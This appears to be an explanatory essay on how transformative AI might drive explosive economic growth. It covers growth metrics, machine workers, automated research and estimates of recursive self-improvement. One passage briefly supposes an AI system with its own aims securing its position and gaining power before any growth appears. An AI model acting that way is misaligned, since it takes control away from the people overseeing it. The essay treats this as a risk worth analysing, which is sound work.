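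But the result is extremely sensitive to the interest rate. Each additional percentage point takes a point off annual growth in well-being, and with a rate four points above that on US Treasury bills, well-being would have more than halved since 1940. Even the main estimate has well-being rising by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and falling by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, which is hard to believe. The problem may be the data, which join estimates from census wages up to 1980 to a single government figure for 2024. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubts that much can be learned from that last step. He also notes that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. The method is promising but needs much better data.

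### Transformation without fast growth

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that growth is often the wrong thing to look at, a problem that better statistics would not solve. He raised his objections in a comment on Karnofsky's summary of forecasts of transformative AI.

One objection is that a GDP threshold does not show what caused the growth. Many things contributed to the industrial revolution, and the same will probably be true of any future acceleration. Vinding imagines that growth rises tenfold while software remains the same share of the economy as today. The software might be essential to that growth without being its main cause, and it is unclear whether it would then count as transformative. The objection seems most serious if growth accelerates slowly, because a tenfold rise over a century would have many possible causes. There would be few plausible causes other than AI if the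 same rise came within a few years of AI taking over most work.

Korinek is similarly wary of treating growth as a single process, because several unrelated processes may have happened to produce what looks like one smooth curve. He compares economic growth with the size of living things, which stayed tiny for billions of years and then increased rapidly up to the dinosaurs. Anyone who extended that curve would have predicted animals tall enough to touch the moon.

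Vinding gives more weight to his other objection, that AI could bring about a completely different future while the world economy grows by only 1% a year. After 150 years at that rate, output would be only about four and a half times today's. But in that time AI might gradually have changed what people value, or allowed one group to fix its own values in place for good. These are among the outcomes that people worried about AI fear most, and a definition based on a growth threshold excludes them.

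The same could happen quickly if somebody used AI to gain power before using it to produce anything. A government with AI that could run factories and laboratories might first use it to build weapons, break codes and watch its opponents. Within three years it might control most of the world, while war shrank the economy. An AI system with its own aims might also secure its position first. Fast growth might come later or never, and anyone waiting to see it in the statistics would notice too late to reverse the outcome. Cotra's definition could still cover such AI because it concerns potential growth, but Davidson's threshold would not.

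Karnofsky agreed that the definition is quite vague. He would not ask superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to forecast with it, but he thought it pointed at something important and had not seen a better way to do so. He said he had in mind a more specific kind of AI that could automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. Vinding replied that if the term is too vague for formal forecasts, it is odd to estimate the chance of transformative AI by a particular year, as Karnofsky had.

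Vinding seems right about the dates, because a probability means little if people could not later agree on whether the event had happened. But a rough idea is enough for Karnofsky's original purpose of deciding which risks deserve attention, since a foundation can prepare for several kinds of upheaval without deciding which meets the definition.

### Other yardsticks

Measuring the share of work that machines do could show a large change that barely affects GDP. Suppose AI takes over half of all office jobs for 95% of what the workers were paid, and the workers find nothing else to do. Output would stay about the same, but millions of people would lose their livelihoods. Two ways to track this are to count the hours of human labour that go into a fixed product, such as a pencil, and to watch capital's share of income. Trammell suggests that a government could pass a universal basic income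 that starts to grow only once capital's share exceeds 80%.

A measure of physical output would capture growth in machines that build other machines, even if falling prices reduced their share of GDP. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect robots to build factories, power plants and more robots, and argue that this expansion is easier to measure than GDP. They note that American farming became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1% of GDP. But counting tonnes and buildings would miss better medicines and software.

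Energy use would capture what machines consume as well as what they build, so it fits Korinek's two islands particularly well. Trammell recommends it for tracking how quickly humanity uses up the universe's resources. But more efficient computers could do far more work with the same electricity, and energy use would not reflect that increase.

Research speed could give the earliest warning, because a discovery can be dangerous long before anyone puts it into mass production. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen if a century of progress happened in a decade. If the last century had gone ten times as fast, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. But it is hard to say what counts as a century of progress. Their calculations use a hundred years of total factor productivity (TFP) growth at 1.25% a year, and economists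 calculate TFP from real GDP, so this measure has the same weighting problems as GDP.

Three imaginary futures show how differently these measures could respond:

| | Free AI medicine adds ten healthy years to most lives | Machines multiply, mainly to supply one another | One regime uses AI to stay in power, with 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Small rise | Rise from new machines, unless their prices collapse | Nothing unusual |
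| Share of work automated | Rise in medicine | Little change if people keep their jobs | Rise in policing and censorship |
| Physical output | Little change | Very large rise | Little change |
| Energy use | Little change | Very large rise | Little change |
| Research speed | Rise in medicine | Uncertain | Possible fall |
| Value of a statistical life | Large rise | Uncertain | Possible fall as freedom disappears |

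None of them would reliably detect the third future. That would require measuring power itself. One starting point is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's chart of GDP and an index of war-making capacity over about four thousand years, in which both rise sharply with the industrial revolution. Growth was a good guide to military power then because the same factories produced consumer goods and weapons. It would be a worse guide if a state could gain a decisive advantage from software while the rest of its economy hardly changed.

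## Machines that replace workers in production

AI could speed up growth without inventing anything, simply by doing the work that people now do in factories, offices and shops. To see how, start with the equation for building capital and divide both sides by the amount of capital:

growth of capital = s × (Y ÷ K) − δ

As before, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate of wear. Y ÷ K is output per unit of capital.

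With a fixed workforce, diminishing returns make output per unit of capital (Y ÷ K) fall as capital grows. An illustrative economy invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, and starts by producing one unit of output a year for every three units of capital. Its capital grows by 3.3% a year at first. If capital's share of income is 35%, that rate falls to 0.3% by the time the capital stock has doubled. Growth stops when output is about a third higher than at the start.

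### When machines are also workers

Now suppose that machines can do every task a worker does, including physical ones. Investors put a fraction w of all capital into machine workers and the rest into ordinary equipment, such as buildings and tools. If one unit of capital buys machines that do the work of θ people, the production function becomes:

Y = A × (θ × w × K)^α × ((1 − w) × K)^(1−α)

This leaves out human workers, who soon make up a tiny part of the workforce. The two exponents add up to 1, so K can be taken outside:

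Y = q × K, where q = A × (θ × w)^α × (1 − w)^(1−α)

The number q is output per unit of capital, and it no longer depends on how much capital there is. Doubling K doubles the machine workers and the tools they use, so output doubles as well. Diminishing returns disappear, and both capital and output grow at a constant rate:

growth = s × q − δ

That rate can be low or high. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

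| Share of output invested | Output per unit of capital | Wear per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 1/3 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 1/3 | 5% | 28% |
| 25% | 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 40% | 1 | 10% | 30% |

The first row uses the same numbers as the economy with a fixed workforce. Replacing the workers lets growth of 3.3% continue instead of fading, but it doesn't make growth explosive. Because output is only a third of capital, growth would fall just short of 30% even if people invested all output.

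Nobody knows what q would be. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses the same formula and says he has no credible estimate of q for a capital stock that includes robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. He takes a growth rate of 18% from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, as a published benchmark rather than an empirical estimate. In that model, output is half the capital stock, wear is 10% and the investment share is 56%. With an investment share of 25% and 5% wear, output would have to be 92% of capital to give the same growth.

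### How quickly machines pay for themselves

Capital takes 1/q years to produce output worth its own cost. That is three years in the first row of the table and one year in the last.

A single robot might do far better. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines one that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. It would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. The price is plausible, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500.

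But this calculation uses today's wages, and the price of an hour's work would fall once robots became plentiful. It also counts only the robot, which needs a workplace, materials, electricity and computing. The economy's growth rate depends on the payback time of the whole collection of machines, including the factories and power stations that take longest to build.

Binder estimates this from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 American tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He replaces the workers with robots and chips and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.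 Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result.

This is the most concrete estimate of how fast an automated economy could copy itself, and it is far above 30% a year. But it covers the volume of machinery, materials and energy, which Binder does not convert into GDP. It also applies to an economy that already has its robots. In his simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, and then two years to double again.

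Long construction times reduce growth even after the transition. If a factory takes several years to build, the factories that open this year were paid for out of the smaller output of several years ago. In the illustrative economy that grows by 30%, a one-year delay between paying for capital and using it cuts growth to about 23%, and a three-year delay cuts it to about 16%. Slow construction can therefore keep an economy below the 30% threshold when it would have reached it without delays. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their own model.

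Chip supply also limits how quickly a machine workforce could get started. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if the software were as efficient as the human brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If the trend continued, in a little over three years the chips could run about 165 million digital workers, as many as the United States has human workers.

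### A model with falling computer prices

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson, presents an early model of an economy with machine workers. In Hanson's model, computers at first only help people, because machines that could replace them cost too much. Computer prices halve every two years, and once machine workers are cheap enough, investors buy as many as the economy can use.

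He chose deliberately cautious numbers. Doubling every input at once raises output by only about 70%. The response of output to each input is 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for other capital. The population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. Halving every two years corresponds to a continuous fall in computer prices of 34.7% a year, so growth before machine workers arrive is:

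(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Afterwards, computers provide labour as well, and the number of people no longer matters:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

World output then doubles every 18 months, roughly as fast as computing improves. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the result as growth of about 40% a year.

Almost all of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stayed constant, the second formula would give 1 ÷ 0.23, which is again 4.3%. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be about 25%. Hanson also lets machines do physical jobs and prices them like computers, so his model assumes that a robot's arms, motors and batteries get cheaper as fast as its chips. Metal and motors have not historically fallen in price that fast, so 45% looks too high for an economy that does much physical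 work.

The model also raises the figure by assuming that capital never wears out and that investors can build it instantly. But it assumes that general technology improves no faster in the richer economy, which holds growth down, as do the strongly diminishing returns. The model is most useful for showing how much growth depends on the price of a machine worker.

### Imperfect substitutes for workers

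Growth can continue even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. In their review of the theory (revised 2026), Trammell and Korinek find that it is enough for capital to become a gross substitute for labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them rises above 1.

The building firm's formula shows why it matters whether σ is above or below 1, if machines take the place of plans and human labour takes the place of bricklaying. With σ at 2 and a fixed number of people, output per machine falls as machines are added, but never below a quarter of a unit. Investment can therefore sustain growth as long as a quarter of the share of output invested exceeds the rate at which machines wear out. With σ below 1, output per machine falls towards zero and growth stops.

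A quarter of a unit may still be too little for fast growth. If people invest 40% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth settles at 5%. Trammell and Korinek therefore make an exception for economies that save almost nothing or whose machines reproduce slowly, but otherwise expect a dramatic acceleration under almost any standard assumptions. If technology also makes machines more productive each year, q rises and so does the growth rate. In the illustrative economy that grows by 30% a year, raising q by 1.2% a year would increase growth to about 41% after twenty years.

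Some of their results describe only the very long run and are consistent with slow growth for many generations before then. They add land and other natural resources, which nobody can build, and give them a 5% share of income. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. If total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1.2% a year, the economy eventually grows by 24% a year, compared with about 1.8% in an economy where capital's share is a third. But the first economy in the table, with 25% investment and output at a third of capital, would begin at about 4% and take roughly 190 years to reach 20%.

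Trammell and Korinek also show that robots could become worthwhile without getting cheaper. Nobody today would buy a machine that costs $300,000 a year to do a job that pays $50,000. But if wages rose by 2% a year, the job would pay more than $360,000 after a century, and the machine would be profitable. In this case, expensive robots would delay full automation but not prevent it.

### Larger economies with better technology

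Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth would keep accelerating once machines could do all the work. Copying every factory, tool and worker should double output even with the same technology. A larger economy can also spend more on research, and every factory can use the resulting inventions at the same time. So doubling all the physical inputs eventually more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. With machine workers, more output would again lead to more workers, as it did until the late nineteenth century.

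They find that this works even if copying is imperfect. Using an estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates as long as doubling the physical inputs raises output by at least 60%. Most estimates for modern economies are well above that. The argument holds only if machines replace workers in physical production as well as in offices, because a shortage of builders or mechanics could bring back the diminishing returns. It also depends on research responding to extra spending much as it has in the past.

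Another of their calculations assumes no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30% if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy that invests 20% of its output reaches the threshold if an AI worker costs about $15,000. That is also the estimated cost of enough computing to match a human brain, assuming equally efficient software. If the brain does ten times as much computing as estimated, which is possible, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to invest their entire output. Falling hardware prices could make up for this, since they reportedly halve about every two and a half years.

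The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that advanced industrial robots cost about $100,000 each, though they expect the price to fall as more are made. Adding $100,000 to the cost of every AI worker would cut growth in their formula from 30% to about 7%. This is a pessimistic case, because many workers would need no robot and one robot working day and night could replace several people. Still, the result depends heavily on the assumption that physical labour is cheap.

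The estimates treat physical work in quite different ways:

| Source | Physical work | Cost of robots | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines can do it | Falls as fast as computer prices | 45% a year |
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines can do nearly all of it | Part of output per unit of capital, with no estimate | Depends on investment and payback time |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers can do it | Left out | At least 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough |
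| Binder | Robots do it in every industry | Included, and a small part of the total | Physical output doubles in under two years |

### If AI can do only computer work

AI that works only through a computer would leave diminishing returns to investment in place. Suppose it takes over all office work, while the people who do physical work still receive 30% of income and their number stays fixed. Doubling everything that investors can build would then raise output by 62%. Investment alone would produce a long boom that gradually fades, after which growth in income per person would settle at TFP growth divided by 0.30. If TFP grows by 1.2% a year, income per person would grow by 4% a year, about twice the historical rate in rich countries but far short of a tenfold rise in growth.

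Even this assumes that σ between software and physical work is 1. If it is lower, then, as in the building firm, physical work becomes a weak link and output reaches a fixed limit, even if former office workers retrain.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of automation to 2030, with AI taking over cognitive work and displaced workers looking for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Latham-Proença gets much higher figures for partial automation by interpolating between 2% growth today and 18% under full automation. Growth reaches 12.1% a year if machines take over three quarters of the tasks people still do, and 7.7% if they take over half. In his underlying model, however, adding machines brings diminishing returns as long as people must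 do some tasks, so growth at those rates would probably not last.

The effect of robots on growth depends on which physical work they can do. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build more machines, but making consumer goods and services still takes people. The stock of machines can then grow rapidly without limit. If it grows by 30% a year and capital has a 35% share in producing consumer goods, consumption grows by 10.5% a year. If people are harder to replace than this calculation assumes, consumption grows only as fast as technology makes them more productive. Binder thinks his estimate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters, because his machine economy mainly needs construction, machining and assembly. That is true for the output of steel or weapons, but whether AI can replace doctors and babysitters still affects the living standards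 of people who want their services.

He also doubts that AI could master all computer work yet remain unable to control a robot. Computer work such as designing machines and animating characters already requires spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Human operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the hardware for much skilled work has existed for decades, and the main thing missing has been a cheap operator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also identifies control and cost as the main barriers. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but expect mass production to make the robots cheaper. The price of solar panels per watt, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

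AI is unlikely to stay restricted to computer work permanently, since there would be every reason to put millions of capable AI engineers to work on robots. A long delay is more plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more convincing reasons why explosive growth might not happen, because it could spread the gains over decades. They think the transition from early economic effects to full automation could take at most about 30–40 years.

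### Who would buy the output

If machines did the work, wages might fall and leave most people unable to afford what the machines produced. A reader commenting on the economics website Econlib (2010) asked whether "a small cadre of owners" could provide enough demand to keep the economy going.

The standard reply is that all the money from sales becomes somebody's income. Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100, and wages fall from $65 to $5. The owners of machines now receive $95 instead of $35, so total income is still enough to buy everything. They can spend it on themselves or invest it in robots, factories and power stations, which also adds to demand. In a fast-growing automated economy, firms that make machines would mostly sell to other firms. Demand could still fall short for a time if owners held on to their money, as happens in recessions, but this would be a different problem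 from a permanent lack of income.

Wages would not necessarily fall. In the economy with σ equal to 2, suppose there are equal numbers of people and machines, and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold. Labour's share of income falls from 50% to 9%, but output rises 30-fold, so the average wage is five and a half times as high. Trammell and Korinek find that wages stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology improves only the machines. Wages can fall if owners move equipment from human workers to robots, or if land becomes scarce. Hanson expects wages eventually to fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless people place a special value on human service. Even so, average human income could rise quickly if people kept a constant share of the capital. People who own nothing would need to receive some of that income through taxes, gifts or public ownership.

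The objection is stronger if the owners stop wanting more. Someone with ten houses may see little point in buying an eleventh, or in investing to afford one later. Trammell and Korinek show that growth keeps accelerating unless people's interest in further consumption fades quickly enough as they get richer. If it did, owners would invest less and growth would slow. The world as a whole seems far from that point, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But other people's wants create demand only if someone can pay for them, and a few satisfied owners might choose not to. Even if nobody wanted to consume more, governments and rival firms could keep investing to gain military power or market share.

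## Machines that do research

While other machine workers add to the quantity of labour, machine researchers would improve technology, which makes all existing workers and equipment more productive. How much this could speed up growth depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The ideas production function

Economists describe research with an ideas production function, an equation relating research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the usual version to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

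new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is existing technology and c is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A positive φ means old ideas help researchers find new ones, as computers help chemists. A negative φ means earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

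Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

More research effort raises the top of this fraction, and better technology raises the bottom. Growth is steady when the two rise equally fast:

steady growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort ÷ (1 − φ)

Suppose λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 10/3. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.2% a year, the rate at which total factor productivity (TFP) in US business has grown since 1950. If research effort then stopped growing, technology growth would fall to 0.6% after 25 years and 0.4% after 50. Davidson considers this slowdown highly plausible. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about eighty years while growth in income per person has stayed roughly constant, and slower population growth will probably mean fewer additional researchers.

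Growth accelerates if the top of the fraction rises faster than the bottom:

λ × growth of research effort > (1 − φ) × growth of technology

Human researchers can meet this condition for a while, for example when a country sends more of its people into science. If research effort grew by 8% a year instead of 4%, technology growth would rise from 1.2% to 2.4% and then level off. Even the 8% growth in research effort could not continue once most people who could do research were doing it.

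### Researchers that an economy can build

If machines could do the research, better technology would lead to more output, and output would pay for more researchers. Let E be the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1%. The condition for acceleration becomes:

λ × E > 1 − φ

For human researchers in today's rich countries, E is about zero, because higher output does not lead to more people. Growth could then accelerate by itself only if φ were above 1. For AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers, E is about 1, because software that needs half as much computing lets twice as many copies run.

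An economy that also builds more computers and robots can grow even faster. The modest machine economy of the previous section grew by 3.3% a year without any technological progress. If its machine researchers multiply as fast as its capital stock, and ideas get harder to find as quickly as in the illustration above, output grows by about 4.5% a year at first. Growth then accelerates because each improvement in technology raises output per machine, which allows faster investment and faster growth in research. Output grows by about 9% a year after thirty years and by 30% after about sixty. In this model, the growing difficulty of finding ideas delays the acceleration but does not prevent it. The model assumes that machines do all the research and all the physical work, and that land and raw materials never run short.

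### Ten thousand years of acceleration

A similar loop may have driven growth for most of history. Ord describes how a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer found that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to the size of the population. In Kremer's model, a larger population had more ideas, and better technology fed more people, so population and technology both grew faster and faster.

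Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a power-law curve to estimates of gross world product (GWP) going back to 10,000 BCE. The curve follows the rise in growth from about 0.03% to 0.3% to 3% a year, and it reaches infinity around 2047. On such a curve, the growth rate doubles each time the number of years left until that date halves. If growth was 0.3% in 1400, with 647 years left, it should be about 9% in 2026, with 21 years left. The IMF expects 3.1%, so growth is already far below the rate the curve implies.

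Davidson argues that the loop broke when birth rates fell after about 1880, and that AI could restore it. This makes the mechanism more credible but removes the reason to expect explosive growth around 2047. The new loop would start whenever AI could replace researchers and workers, and the ancient record has no bearing on when that would happen.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report, Ben Jones calls growth data from before the nineteenth century poor. He still thinks growth must have accelerated greatly, because people need a minimum income to survive and US income is now only about 100 times that minimum. If US income per person had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been about $400 in 1770, based on the 1870 figure of $3,000. That is less than a hundredth of recent income and too little to live on.

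Roodman's curve requires the acceleration to have been gradual, which is much less certain. If growth stayed near zero until a single jump in the nineteenth century, there is no trend to extend.

Jones prefers percentage points to ratios because the ratio depends heavily on the estimate of ancient growth. If ancient growth was 0.03% a year rather than 0.3%, the rise to 3% is a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Extrapolating from the ratio would then support future growth of 300% a year or more. In percentage points, the increase is about 3 whichever estimate is right, and people have never experienced an increase anywhere near 30 points.

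Davidson accepted that this weakens his argument, but replied with a story about two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and might do so again. The other says that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% would be absurdly fast. The first economist would have been right. Davidson would also count only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes the smallest ones.

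His story is a good warning against dismissing 30% growth because it sounds absurd, but it is set just before the pattern held. The second tenfold rise took less than a tenth as long as the first, so an economist who extended that pattern in 1900 would have wrongly expected 30% growth by the 1940s. History therefore gives some reason to keep the possibility open, but very little reason to expect it at any particular time.

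Jones also finds the consequences hard to imagine. Growth of 30% a year would make people roughly 1,000 times richer in 25 years, whereas all of history so far has raised American incomes to about 100 times the minimum for survival. Davidson answered that average income could rise a hundredfold, from about $10,000 to $1 million, if everyone consumed what some rich people already do. At 30% a year, this would take about 18 years. It would need no new products, but it would need a vast number of houses, vehicles and household staff, so his reply holds only if machines can do physical work too.

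### Curves that reach infinity

Nothing in a real economy can become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on models that predict infinite output takes the prediction literally. Such a model could still be accurate over a long range before some limit takes over. Similarly, an exponential curve can describe the early growth of an animal population very well, even though overcrowding eventually stops that growth.

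He also shows that reaching infinity requires the feedback to become instantaneous. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, designing and building each generation takes some minimum time. If no round could take less than three months, computers would be 32 times as fast after four years and would then get 16 times faster every year.

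Growth can therefore be faster than exponential for a long time without ever reaching infinity, and Ord thinks this is the normal case when each round takes a definite time. The objection rules out infinite growth, but it does not show that growth would stop accelerating before it reached 30% a year.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns to research are a more practical obstacle. In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has required more and more researchers, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out. Their paper concerns research and development (R&D) on AI itself. The number that matters most there is the return to research effort:

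r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Research effort then grows as fast as software efficiency, so E is 1 and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too few researchers to find the next one as quickly, and progress slows. In the economy-wide illustration above, r was only 0.3, but growth accelerated because investment kept adding machines.

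Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of r for different kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it.

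Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Using an average λ of 1.40 and 1 − φ of 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

These numbers are uncertain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, which most versions of the model rule out because researchers get in each other's way. The estimate may therefore include gains from other sources. Chan and colleagues note that the data come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, which would make r too low.

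The model also sets no minimum time for a round of research. By the third doubling, efficiency would have to double in less than three months, but training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing AI model or by making training more efficient. Nobody knows how much time either approach would save.

### When AI does AI research

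AI research is a likely place for the loop to begin. It happens mostly on computers, progress is often easy to measure, and a developer can use a better AI system to help develop the next one almost immediately. Better chips, by contrast, take years of manufacturing and construction.

There could be millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, every day. In one set of research tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that allowed them up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

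Even a large number of AI systems will be held back by the research tasks they cannot do. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks without enlarging the workforce. Progress can keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing only if the returns to research are above 1 for both.

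Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on noisy data from past AI development. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving; published estimates differ about tenfold. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing to train models and run experiments, which could slow progress further.

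*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how serious a shortage of computing for experiments would be. It compares how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per employee. That pattern gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which suggests that more AI researchers could make up for limited computing, perhaps by designing better experiments.

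But leading models also grew during those years, so testing an idea at nearly full size took more computing. When Whitfill and Wu measure the number of such tests a company could run, rather than its raw computing, σ falls to about zero. Adding researchers without adding tests would then achieve nothing. More efficient software would not help either if developers used the freed computing to train larger models, because the tests would have to grow as well. With σ below 1, an explosion on fixed computers would require φ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

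The data cannot show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and others, in the study discussed below, cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024. If that is correct, the assumption is far off, at least for that year. An experiment that gave research teams different amounts of staff and computing would be much more informative, though expensive.

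### What AI companies have measured

AI companies now publish some figures on how much their own systems contribute. These come from Chan and colleagues and from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
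| Anthropic | Share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | From about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing that its own staff's AI coding tools use | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier |

These changes are large, but none of the four measures shows how quickly AI is improving. An engineer who adds eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as many useful discoveries. The OpenAI figure measures how much the company spends on AI coding, and it could rise a hundredfold from a very small base.

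Anthropic has also compared people and AI on research decisions. In April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This is a more relevant measure, because choosing what to try next is an important part of research. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

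Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results on one scale. In their data, software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by around 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by about 2.7, or add about 15% per point.

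The actual productivity gain per point appears to be lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At the threshold rate, those 16 points would have made research roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's engineers recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. In a wider survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

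They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software improves. In one of the estimates they list, efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would make the return to research about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% figure. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's greater use of AI coding suggests, the threshold is higher than 15%.

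### From faster AI to faster growth

An explosion in AI research might barely affect world output at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve software, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI can learn quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A system that became excellent at shortening training runs might improve its successors rapidly but still be mediocre at managing a hospital or repairing machinery.

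Progress in AI can also draw on the wider economy, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues use a framework by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which several such loops work together. As an illustration, if software improvements alone supply a feedback strength of 0.6, revenue spent on training computers and data supplies 0.3, and revenue spent on computers for research supplies 0.2, the total is 1.1. Because this is above 1, progress accelerates, although no single loop could sustain this.

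Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study the automation of both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues report that, in their model, automating both fast enough could in principle produce explosive growth even while some tasks remain hard to automate. Automating both is a stronger route to higher GDP than automating software research alone, because cheaper hardware can also expand production. It is also slower, because factories and power stations take years to build.

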